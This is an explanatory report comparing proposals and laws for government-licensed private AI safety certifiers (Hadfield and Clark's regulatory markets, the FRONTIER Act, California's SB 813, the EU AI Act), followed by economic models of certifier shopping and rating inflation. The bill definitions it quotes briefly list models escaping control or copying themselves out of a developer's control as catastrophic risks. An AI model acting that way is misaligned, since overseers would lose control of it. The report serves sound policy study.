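# Competition among private AI safety certifiers under government standards and licence withdrawal

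## What are private AI safety certifiers, and why might competition among them raise standards?

A private AI safety certifier is a company or non-profit organisation that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet a public safety standard. Developers here are the companies that build or deploy AI systems. In most versions of the idea, the government licenses several certifiers for the same kind of work, and they compete for developers, who each choose one and pay its fees. Recent American laws and bills call such a certifier an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

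The case for private certifiers rests on two gaps in current AI governance that Hadfield and Clark (2026) identify in *Regulatory Markets*. The first is a technical deficit. Legislators can demand that a system be "fair" or "robust", but they have not worked out what those words mean for how a model must perform. The second is a democratic deficit. Standards bodies and developers have the engineers to fill in the detail, but in doing so they settle questions of public values without answering to any electorate. A licensed certifier would provide the engineering expertise, while an elected government would still decide how safe AI systems must be.

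A developer that chooses and pays its own certifier may look for a lenient one. This is called certifier shopping, a term that also covers suppressing an unfavourable assessment. A certifier that needs the fees may go along with it and end up serving the firms it checks instead of the public, which is called capture. Advocates of the scheme accept that this danger is real, but answer that the government can withdraw the certifier's licence.

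### Who licenses, pays and checks whom

Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses certifiers, and requires developers to hire one. An outcome standard specifies a result but not how to achieve it. The standard may be a number, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.

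The certifier writes the detailed requirements for meeting the government's standards, monitors the developers that have signed up with it and penalises those that break the rules. Its powers come partly from its contract with the developer and partly from the government's authorisation. Hadfield and Clark call it a "private regulator", which fits because the role they envisage goes well beyond an annual inspection. For example, a certifier of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to identify behaviour that makes accidents more likely. Developers must have a certifier, but they can choose which one and can switch.

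Developers pay certifiers, certifiers check developers, and the government checks certifiers. Before granting a licence, the government evaluates whether the applicant's methods can deliver the required outcome. Afterwards, it audits the certifier. Hadfield and Clark suggest that in banking, officials could randomly sample transactions from one certifier's clients to see how much money laundering had gone undetected. A back-check is a second, independent test of something a certifier has already assessed. When a certifier fails, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or withdraw it. If the licence is withdrawn, the certifier can no longer certify and loses the licence value, which is the present value of the future profits the licence would have brought. The government also has fewer firms to watch, perhaps five or ten certifiers instead of a thousand companies.

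In traditional command-and-control regulation, the government writes specific rules and punishes breaches, with no intermediary. In self-regulation, firms choose both the standard and the means of meeting it. Existing law already mixes public and private checking. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems certify themselves, and only some must go to a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess products against EU law. In 2017, Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal set out a theory of such arrangements that places an intermediary between regulator and target (R → I → T instead of R → T). An intermediary can be any body that works with a regulator to change how the target behaves, whether it is an auditing company, a campaigning group or another public agency. Regulators recruit intermediaries for expertise and capacity they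 lack. Hadfield and Clark build on this theory but add competition among certifiers. They expect the prospect of profit to draw investors and engineers into inventing new ways of testing and controlling AI.

### From a book on law to a proposal for AI

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor now at Johns Hopkins University, introduced the model in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, about the failure of legal systems to keep up with a complex global economy. Her conference paper from the same year, *Superregulation*, describes private regulators that compete for clients and need government approval, which depends on how well they achieve targets such as an accident rate or a limit on the release of toxins. A Quartz opinion article on the same idea, *We've disrupted technology now it's time to disrupt its regulation*, applied it to companies like Uber. According to the article, a certifier has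 to satisfy governments to keep its licence, while also satisfying clients by making controls cheaper and more flexible.

In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Hadfield describes providers of regulation competing on cost and quality. The papers on AI drop quality as a basis for competition, for reasons that are important to the argument below.

The first of those papers, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), circulated from December 2019, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI. Its worked example was commercial drones and the danger of adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input very slightly so that a model misreads it. Certifiers would test the drones' models against a stock of attacks that they never showed to clients. Clark and Hadfield also reviewed private checking in other industries. They cited the credit rating agencies before the 2008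 financial crisis as a warning that, without strong oversight, private regulators may "compete" only by lowering their standards.

The 2026 article, in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, keeps the structure but changes the main example from drones to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. By then Clark had co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers that such a scheme would cover. The idea had also gained supporters in the meantime. In January 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for a market in AI testing companies. That April, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre that Hadfield used to direct, gathered 33 experts to discuss how to put the idea into practice. According to the institute's summary, *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they thought the foundations were in place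 but governments still needed clear safety goals, technical staff, a licensing system and pilot projects.

Two other advocates, Dean Ball and the non-profit Fathom, changed the approach by making participation voluntary. Ball, then a Fathom fellow, names Hadfield and Clark among his largest influences in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a developer that opts in to certification is protected from tort liability (lawsuits over injury or loss) when the harm comes from a customer's misuse of its model. The developer loses this protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Fathom promotes the IVO model, and in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers that opt in gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman have argued together for the approach, in the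 form of a Californian bill, SB 813, in an interview that Fathom posted as *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*.

Whether certification is compulsory or voluntary affects how strict a certifier can be without losing clients. If the law requires certification, developers can leave a strict certifier only for another one, but under a voluntary scheme they can also go uncertified. No developer will then adopt a standard that costs more to meet than the legal protection is worth. Ball welcomes this competition with ordinary tort law as a market test of his scheme.

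### Licensed red-teaming for bioweapon risk

Red teaming means attacking a model to see whether it can be made to produce harmful output. Developers already do this with their own staff and with outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which is why Hadfield and Clark think it is a promising place to start. In their example, the policy aim is to reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to create a biological weapon.

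The government would first announce when it expects to license red-teaming firms and the date by which every frontier developer must have a fee-based contract with one of them. This requirement would apply equally to open-source and closed-source models. The government would then set up an expert group to license the firms. Since nobody yet understands well how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, or how to find such weaknesses, the group would start with a general principle and leave numerical scores for later. A firm's work would have to warrant "high confidence" that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attempts to use it to help non-state actors produce toxins in the US Centers for Disease Control's bioterror categories.

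The experts would decide as they went along what counts as high confidence or state of the art. They would give early guidance to firms planning to apply, base their first decisions on those firms' submissions, and then review licensees' systems, technology and performance, fairly often at first. They would add further requirements or specific metrics as they gained experience. Hadfield and Clark expect the supply of certifiers to grow in response, as non-profit research groups attract larger donations or become companies and seek investors.

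This is an unusual outcome standard. A government can count self-driving car crashes and check whether one certifier's clients have too many. Bioweapon attacks are too rare to assess this way, and a single one could be catastrophic, so in practice the expert group would judge the quality of a firm's tests. How strict the standard is would depend on that judgement.

The example also raises a problem for competition among certifiers. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, because each certifier needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some of them. Ball points out that frontier systems come from a small number of firms, though he considers this an advantage because it makes them more visible to the law. Hadfield and Clark propose limits on market share, rules that make it easier to switch certifiers, and licences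 from many countries at once, which would give each certifier a larger pool of clients, but none of these remedies would increase the number of frontier developers.

### Why certifiers are not supposed to compete on safety

Certifiers in a regulatory market compete on the cost and efficiency of their services. Hadfield and Clark specify that certifiers do not compete on quality, meaning how far they achieve the public goal. To win and keep a licence, a certifier has to show that its approach delivers the outcome the government has set. It may look for a cheaper or cleverer way to meet that standard, but if it drops below the standard to please a client, it risks its whole business.

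Suppose the government requires certifiers to use a testing method that catches at least 90 per cent of a hidden set of attacks. One certifier catches 97 per cent and charges $5 million, while another catches 90 per cent and charges $3 million. Both are licensed, and a developer gets the same legal clearance from either. Unless the developer has its own reasons to want the more thorough testing, it will choose the second certifier, which is cheaper and will find fewer problems for it to fix. The first certifier must then cut back its testing or lose clients, so both end up at 90 per cent. More competitors would lower the price without changing the level of testing. Certifiers would not drop further, to 80 per cent, only because they believe the government would notice and act.

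On the advocates' own account, competition pushes certifiers to lower their standards towards the government minimum, and the threat of losing their licence is meant to stop them from going below it. Any rise in standards would have to come from something else.

The government can raise standards by setting a high minimum. In a compulsory scheme, the minimum applies to every developer the law covers, including those that would otherwise have done little testing, so even a moderate one could improve on self-regulation. This improvement comes from the standard and its enforcement. Competition contributes by lowering the cost of compliance, which may make a high minimum easier to defend politically.

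Hadfield and Clark hope mainly that competition will produce better testing methods. A government cannot usefully demand a level of safety that nobody knows how to measure, and they cite a 2024 estimate by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that only two per cent of AI research concerns safety. A market would reward people for developing the missing methods. Clark and Hadfield imagined the safety team of a company like OpenAI leaving to form a start-up, showing governments that its tools work, and then selling them to developers. In their drone example, certifiers would compete to make a model robust at lower cost and with less damage to its performance.

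Cheaper testing methods are not necessarily stricter. A certifier that halves the cost of meeting the minimum standard can profit at once, but one that invents an attack exposing faults its rivals miss becomes less attractive to developers who would rather not hear about them. It profits from the invention only if customers or the government reward it. The bioweapon principle may help because it refers to testing that withstands "state-of-the-art" attacks. Depending on how the expert group reads that phrase, one firm's advance could become every licensee's obligation at the next review. Clark and Hadfield also proposed rewarding certifiers directly for exceeding the minimum. Favourable publicity from the government's oversight reports might win a certifier more clients, particularly where consumers care about safety, or the government could temporarily grant it exclusive access to part of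 the market.

International licensing might also help raise standards. Hadfield and Clark describe a hypothetical market in which seven certifiers check facial recognition systems for equal treatment of demographic groups. Canada licenses all seven, Japan the first six and the United Arab Emirates the last four. A developer that wants to sell in all three countries with a single certifier has to use the fourth, fifth or sixth, so a certifier gains by satisfying the most demanding government. The effect is limited because certifiers can also tailor their requirements to each country, so a strict rule in one may not apply in the others.

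The remaining hope is that certifiers will watch each other, since one that loses business to a cheating rival has a motive to expose it. This would hold certifiers to the government's minimum standard but would not raise them above it.

Ball's version needs a different defence against a race to the bottom, because it initially has no minimum standards set by government. Each certifier publishes its own technical standards, and a government commission licenses certifiers on their competence and independence, without broad powers to make rules. Certifiers can therefore compete on the standards themselves, which Hadfield and Clark rule out. Ball's defence is a collective penalty. If one client's model causes major harm and the certifier is found to have been negligent, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and all its clients then lose their liability protection. A careful developer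 thus has a reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency. Ball concedes that the penalty is blunt, and he intends its bluntness to limit its use to serious misconduct.

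## What powers do current laws and bills give governments over certifiers?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Congress has not passed, comes close to the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark propose. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire a federally licensed certifier, and would require the government to withdraw the certifier's licence if its work was inadequate. California has enacted a voluntary scheme that gives the state much weaker powers. Connecticut and Illinois have taken smaller steps. The EU has detailed rules for disciplining notified bodies, but these bodies do not assess frontier models.

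### Which developers would need a certifier under the FRONTIER Act

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places more duties on larger developers, and only "very large" ones would need a licensed IVO. A developer is "very large" if it and its affiliates have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies qualify.

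A developer would need a licensed certifier only if it exceeded both thresholds. One that had raised and spent $20 billion but earned little would be exempt, however capable its models were. The Commerce Department could later raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the same period, would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would need no licence and would check only whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass by following it. An IVO would judge whether the framework itself is adequate, along with the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards. It would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

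The IVO would apply a public standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The standard would be less demanding if the government counted the benefits generously.

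### How a certifier would get a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan listing the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it intends to use. The plan would also explain how the applicant will prescribe corrections for any faults it finds, check that the developer has made them, and update its methods as models change. It would name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

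Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. Panels of experts on particular risks would give advice. The bill would set the required outcome and let certifiers propose their own ways of testing for it. Fathom praised this approach when the bill's sponsors introduced it, arguing that a testing method written into law would soon fall behind the technology.

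The word "ensure" is hard to apply because the science of testing frontier models is immature. An official who read it literally might find no applicant good enough. Developers would then have no duty to hire a certifier, because that duty begins one year after the government first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. A looser reading would let certifiers start work sooner, but a licence would be weaker evidence that their methods work.

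### When the government would have to withdraw the licence

The licensing rules would have to list findings that oblige the Under Secretary to withdraw a licence. The bill requires the list to include these:

- The certifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The certifier departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
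- Models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.
- Changes in technology have made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5 of the bill, which governs assessments and reports.

Withdrawal is mandatory once the Under Secretary makes one of these findings. The rules must also cover situations that call for corrective action, so a milder response is possible when the evidence does not support a listed finding. Some of the listed findings require a serious failing, but the one about section 5 does not, so on its face a certifier could lose its licence for delivering a single opinion a day late.

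The finding about verified models is the strictest because it depends on results. The government needs to show only that the models fell short of the standard, without proving that the certifier was careless or waiting for an accident. The certifier can then keep its licence by proving that it reported the relevant fault and recommended corrections that would have been adequate. It must also prove that the models failed because the developer did not make those corrections, and that no weakness in its own assessment or methods contributed.

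Suppose a government laboratory discovers that a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, and concludes that the model falls below the standard. The certifier keeps its licence if it had reported this weakness and recommended a filter that would have fixed it, but the developer never installed the filter. It loses its licence if the developer installed the recommended filter and the filter proved too weak. It also loses its licence if it missed the weakness, even if it used the best tests available at the time.

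The defence gives a certifier a strong reason to report every fault it finds, even when it is tempted to please a client, because an unreported fault could end its business. It may also lead certifiers to fill their reports with minor warnings, making it harder for officials to pick out the serious ones. A certifier that finds a fault nobody knows how to repair would still have to recommend an adequate correction, which might mean telling the developer to restrict the model or take it off the market.

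A harder case is a certifier that misses a fault, discovers it months later and reports it. The bill requires this report within seven days after the certifier concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The report satisfies the first part of the defence if it also recommends an adequate correction, but the model fell short in the meantime, partly because of the certifier's own assessment. Under a strict reading of the bill, the certifier would have to report the evidence for withdrawing its own licence. The regulations could treat prompt self-correction more leniently, which would give certifiers less reason to delay such reports.

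The bill also leaves unclear when a certifier has "verified" a model. An IVO writes an assessment of the developer's safeguards and later gives an opinion on the developer's response, but it does not issue a certificate or a pass mark. A certifier that had judged the safeguards inadequate could argue that it never verified the model.

### What a certifier could see, report and enforce

Section 5 of the bill requires the developer to give a certifier access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information the certifier reasonably needs. The developer may impose narrow security and confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets, and the certifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

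The certifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This prevents one form of certifier shopping, because a developer cannot suppress an unfavourable report that the government already has. The certifier's lead assessor must sign to confirm that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer then has 14 days to describe the corrections it has made or intends to make, and the certifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether they are adequate. The developer must include that opinion in a follow-up report to the Under Secretary, due 30 days after it received the assessment. By the same deadline, it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the certifier's full report.

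The certifier can never order the developer to do anything. A developer faces civil penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire an IVO, blocks its access or misses a report, but section 5 sets no penalty for rejecting the certifier's recommendations. An IVO can only report on its clients, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, which could punish them. A developer that receives a bad report faces publicity and officials who know about the problem, and it may decide to accept both.

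Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could directly stop a model only in an emergency. A certifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development or use. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make developers close gaps earlier. Without that power, a gap could stay open through several critical reports as long as catastrophe did not appear imminent.

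The developer chooses its certifier, and section 5 has no rule on payment. The bill bans the unlicensed annual auditors from accepting fees that depend on their findings, but it does not extend this ban to IVOs. Instead, it leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The Under Secretary would also have to explain in those rules how a certifier can be independent of the AI industry if most of its income comes from one or two of about five possible clients. Section 5 also sets no minimum contract length and does not limit a developer's right to dismiss its certifier. After a critical report, which it could not hide, a developer could therefore look for a more lenient certifier to write the next one.

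The Under Secretary can check for leniency by requiring a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The bill does not require a different certifier to do the new assessment, so the value of this check would depend on whom the government asked. The government can also inspect unredacted reports and supporting materials, which both the certifier and the developer must keep for at least five years.

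The threat of losing a licence matters more because the bill removes most other sanctions, leaving a merely careless certifier with little else to fear. If a model causes a catastrophe, claimants can sue the licensed certifier that assessed it only for death or serious physical injury caused by the certifier's wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property could not sue the certifier. Certifiers may not knowingly misrepresent facts in their reports, but the civil penalties in section 5 are for developers.

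The FRONTIER Act gives developers no comparable immunity, so it has no equivalent of Ball's collective penalty. A developer whose certifier lost its licence would mainly face the inconvenience of finding a replacement. The bill provides no grace period, although the regulations might.

### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, *SB 813* (2026), published by CalMatters, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can apply for designation as IVOs, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose the designation. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary framework.

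No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and the law sets no level of safety for AI systems to reach. The agency must instead consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. California's law is clearer than the federal bill about how certifiers are paid. A certifier may charge the developer reasonable market rates, but it may not accept payment that depends in any way on the result.

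The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the certifier's integrity, objectivity or competence. The law does not make any of these an automatic ground for ending a designation. It also has no equivalent of the federal finding about models that fall short, so if an AI system causes serious harm after a favourable assessment, the agency would have to treat this as evidence of incompetence or a breach of standards.

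California would have limited ways to find such evidence. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its methods and discloses any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. It does not have to send its assessments of individual developers, and the law gives the agency no express power to order back-checks. An auditor that lost its designation could keep working, since the law does not reserve AI auditing for IVOs. It would lose the right to call itself a state-designated certifier, and the effect of that would depend on how much clients value the title.

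### How California dropped the liability shield

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have made the title much more valuable. They called certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organisations, which the Attorney General would have designated for renewable three-year terms. An applicant would have needed a plan to ensure that risks were acceptably mitigated, including cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and models acting autonomously or copying themselves out of a developer's control. Certifiers could have certified AI models and applications, and decertified those that stopped meeting their requirements.

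In return, developers would have gained protection in court. One version made certification an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, so a developer could defend itself by proving that its model was certified at the time. Legislators then softened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise.

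Later versions removed the protection and proposed a new state commission to oversee certifiers. For a time, the bill would have taken effect only if the legislature also enacted AB 1405, a companion bill on registering AI auditors. The final law drops the commission and the link to AB 1405. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can use the audit in court as evidence that it took care, and the claimant can use a critical audit as evidence that the developer did not.

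Removing the shield avoids one serious danger, since a lenient certificate can no longer protect a careless developer from a claim. It also removes the main benefit that was supposed to attract developers to a voluntary scheme. IVOs will therefore depend on demand from customers, insurers or investors who want an independent assessment. The weaker that demand is, the less influence the state will gain from its power to end an IVO's designation.

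### Connecticut, Illinois and the future of the federal bill

Connecticut has chosen a pilot with up to five IVOs. The cap makes the pilot easier to supervise, but it also protects the chosen certifiers from new competitors, so the results may not show how an open market would behave. Illinois's SB 315 instead uses audits of frontier developers. The federal bill requires an annual outside audit without licensing the auditors. Under that approach, the government can penalise a developer for skipping an audit, but it has no licence to withdraw if the auditor does poor work.

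The FRONTIER Act in its July form would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing and independent verification. California's IVO scheme would probably survive because it imposes no duty on developers. Illinois's audits are at greater risk. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that, according to Trahan's office, the sponsors' wider federal package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

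The July text is unlikely to become law unchanged. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan. In September, its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Trahan, the Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement.

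It would also let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Trahan published a summary of this change on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). There was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, when Keith reported on the debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and its rules on licence withdrawal could change.

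### How the EU disciplines notified bodies

The EU's AI Act has the most developed procedure for acting against a certifier, but the procedure covers only notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk systems, such as some that use biometric identification. General-purpose models come under separate rules that the European Commission enforces through its AI Office. A company that needs a notified body pays for the assessment and can usually choose any body with the right designation. For some biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead.

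Under Article 36 of the Act, the national authority that designated a notified body must investigate without delay if it has good reason to think that the body is neglecting its duties or no longer meets the requirements for notified bodies, such as competence and independence. The body can respond to the objections. If the authority confirms the problem, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. Under the American bill, by contrast, every finding on the list leads to withdrawal.

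The Act also protects clients that have done nothing wrong. A notified body that loses some or all of its designation has ten days to tell its clients. The authority must assess the effect on the certificates the body has issued and order it to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have granted. After a full withdrawal of designation, other certificates can remain valid for nine months if the relevant national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body agrees in writing to take them over. Notified bodies must also tell one another about certain approvals that they refuse, suspend or withdraw.

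Under Article 37, the Commission can investigate a notified body itself and ask the member state to correct any problem. If the member state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation. The FRONTIER Act has no similar provision for when the Under Secretary is reluctant to withdraw a licence. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed certifiers, but they could not withdraw a licence themselves.

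Governments have had little occasion to use these European powers so far. Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Act since August 2025, but the duties on high-risk systems, which create the demand for assessments, do not apply yet. An amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

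Under the federal bill, an IVO could lose its licence because of how a client's model turned out, whereas the Californian and European laws base withdrawal on faults in the certifier's own conduct or competence.

| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | California's SB 813 (as signed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Congress sets a general risk standard; certifiers propose methods for government approval | The state sets criteria for certifiers but no safety level for AI systems | EU law sets requirements; technical standards fill in the detail |
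| Who chooses the certifier? | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer |
| Who pays? | Section 5 does not specify; regulations would cover conflicts of interest | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result | The developer |
| Is certification compulsory? | Yes, for very large frontier developers | No | Only for some high-risk systems |
| What are the grounds for withdrawal? | A misleading plan, serious departure from it, lost independence, substandard models, obsolete methods or a breach of section 5 | Factors to consider include breaches of standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and doubts about competence | Failure to meet the requirements for notified bodies or to fulfil their duties |
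| Must the government act? | Yes, once it makes a listed finding | No automatic duty | Yes, but it can restrict or suspend instead of withdrawing |

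## Does competition by itself make certifiers stricter or more lenient?

American and European rules mostly let developers choose their certifier, so certifiers compete for clients. Economists have two opposite accounts of the effect. If buyers rely on certificates and certifiers report honestly, competition can force certifiers to reveal more. But if the certifier's customer is the firm being assessed, and that firm wants a good result, certifiers may compete by being lenient. Studies of credit ratings and car inspections mostly find that competition makes certifiers more lenient. In some other markets it has improved accuracy, and the differences between these two groups of markets help predict its effect in AI.

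### Why a monopoly certifier reveals little

Lizzeri (1999) made the theoretical case for competition in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*. In his model, sellers know how good their products are, buyers do not, and a certifier can find out. The certifier announces its fee and what it will reveal. Sellers decide whether to pay, and buyers then offer what they expect each product to be worth.

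Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and testing costs nothing. If a monopoly certifier promised to publish the exact value of each product it tested, its most profitable fee would be $25. Sellers with products worth more than $50 would pay it, and the rest would sell without a certificate for $25, the average value of the uncertified products. The certifier would earn an average of $12.50 per seller in the market.

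A monopoly certifier can earn far more by revealing almost nothing. Suppose it charges $49 and certifies every product that has any value at all. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless and offer nothing for it. They offer $50 for a certified product, the average value across the whole market. Every seller, even one with a $100 product, pays $49 to keep $1, because the product would sell for nothing without a certificate. Lizzeri shows more generally that, in a class of such markets, a monopolist does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

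Now suppose a rival offers to publish exact values for $5. The seller of the $100 product would keep $95 by switching, and everyone with a product worth more than $6 would also gain. The products left with the first certifier are worth $3 on average, so nobody will pay its $49 fee. To win sellers back, the first certifier has to reveal more and charge less. If the two keep undercutting each other, the fee falls towards the cost of testing and buyers learn what every product is worth. Lizzeri claims only that competition can lead to full disclosure.

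This argument assumes that buyers will pay more for a better product, since that is why good sellers abandon the vague certifier. It also assumes that the certifier measures quality accurately and follows the disclosure rule it has announced. Most importantly, it assumes that the certifier may withhold information but cannot take money to call a bad product good. Roland Strausz later modelled certifiers that producers can bribe. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that bribery would not affect Lizzeri's monopolist, because a certifier that reveals nothing has no better rating to sell. Bribery becomes a danger once certificates carry enough information to be worth falsifying.

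The sellers in Lizzeri's model also cannot change the quality of their products, whereas AI regulation is meant to make developers improve theirs. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let the seller choose the quality. They found that a certifier gives the seller a reason to raise quality, but that it stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

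A pass against a government safety standard is much like the monopolist's certificate, because it shows only that a model meets the standard. Competition could lead certifiers to reveal more only if developers gained by proving that their models exceed the standard.

### How honest certifiers can produce a biased certificate

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to default. The companies that issue bonds pay for most ratings, and they want good ratings more than accurate ones. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models this market with three problems: agencies may understate risk to win business, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value.

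In Bolton and colleagues' model, two competing rating agencies serve investors worse than a monopoly does, even if the agencies' policy on what to report stays the same. An issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can leave it unpublished and buy the other's. As a remedy, they propose that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that every rating an agency produces become public.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty resembles the disclosure part of this remedy, and California's ban on result-based fees resembles the payment part.

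Shopping among certifiers can mislead buyers even when every certifier is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume that each rating agency's estimate is correct on average. Estimates of a simple asset are close together, so its issuer gains little by shopping around, but estimates of a complex asset differ enough for the issuer to profit from publishing only the highest. Having more agencies makes the published ratings more inflated. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that complexity explains why inflated ratings became a problem only in the years before the 2008 crisis, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.

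The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose the standard requires a model to withstand 90 per cent of a set of attacks, and a model's true rate is 85 per cent. Each certifier is honest but uses its own sample of attacks, so it is equally likely to report 80, 85 or 90. A single certifier would wrongly pass the model a third of the time. If the developer consults three and publishes only the best score, the model fails only when all three report less than 90. The chance of that is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30 per cent, so the model passes about 70 per cent of the time.

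| Certifiers consulted | Chance of a pass if the developer publishes the best score | Average published score | Chance of a pass if the government averages all the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 85.0 | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 88.3 | 4% |
| 5 | 87% | 89.3 | 0.4% |

Extra certifiers make a wrongful pass much less likely under full disclosure, because their errors cancel out, but under selective disclosure they give the developer more chances to get a lucky score. If testing were precise enough to put every score within one point of the truth, the model would never pass, however many certifiers the developer tried. If all the certifiers used the same tests and made the same mistakes, shopping around would help the developer little, but averaging the scores would also do little to reduce errors.

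Experienced readers of certificates might learn to discount a published score of 90, but the score would still count as a pass under a law that set the threshold at 90. A compulsory scheme is therefore more exposed to shopping than a market of well-informed buyers. Frontier models are also very different from Skreta and Veldkamp's simple assets, since experts do not yet agree on how to test them.

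### What happened to bond ratings when Fitch grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds for decades. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings where they faced more competition. They used data from 1995 to 2006 and calculated Fitch's market share from about 1.1 million bond ratings.

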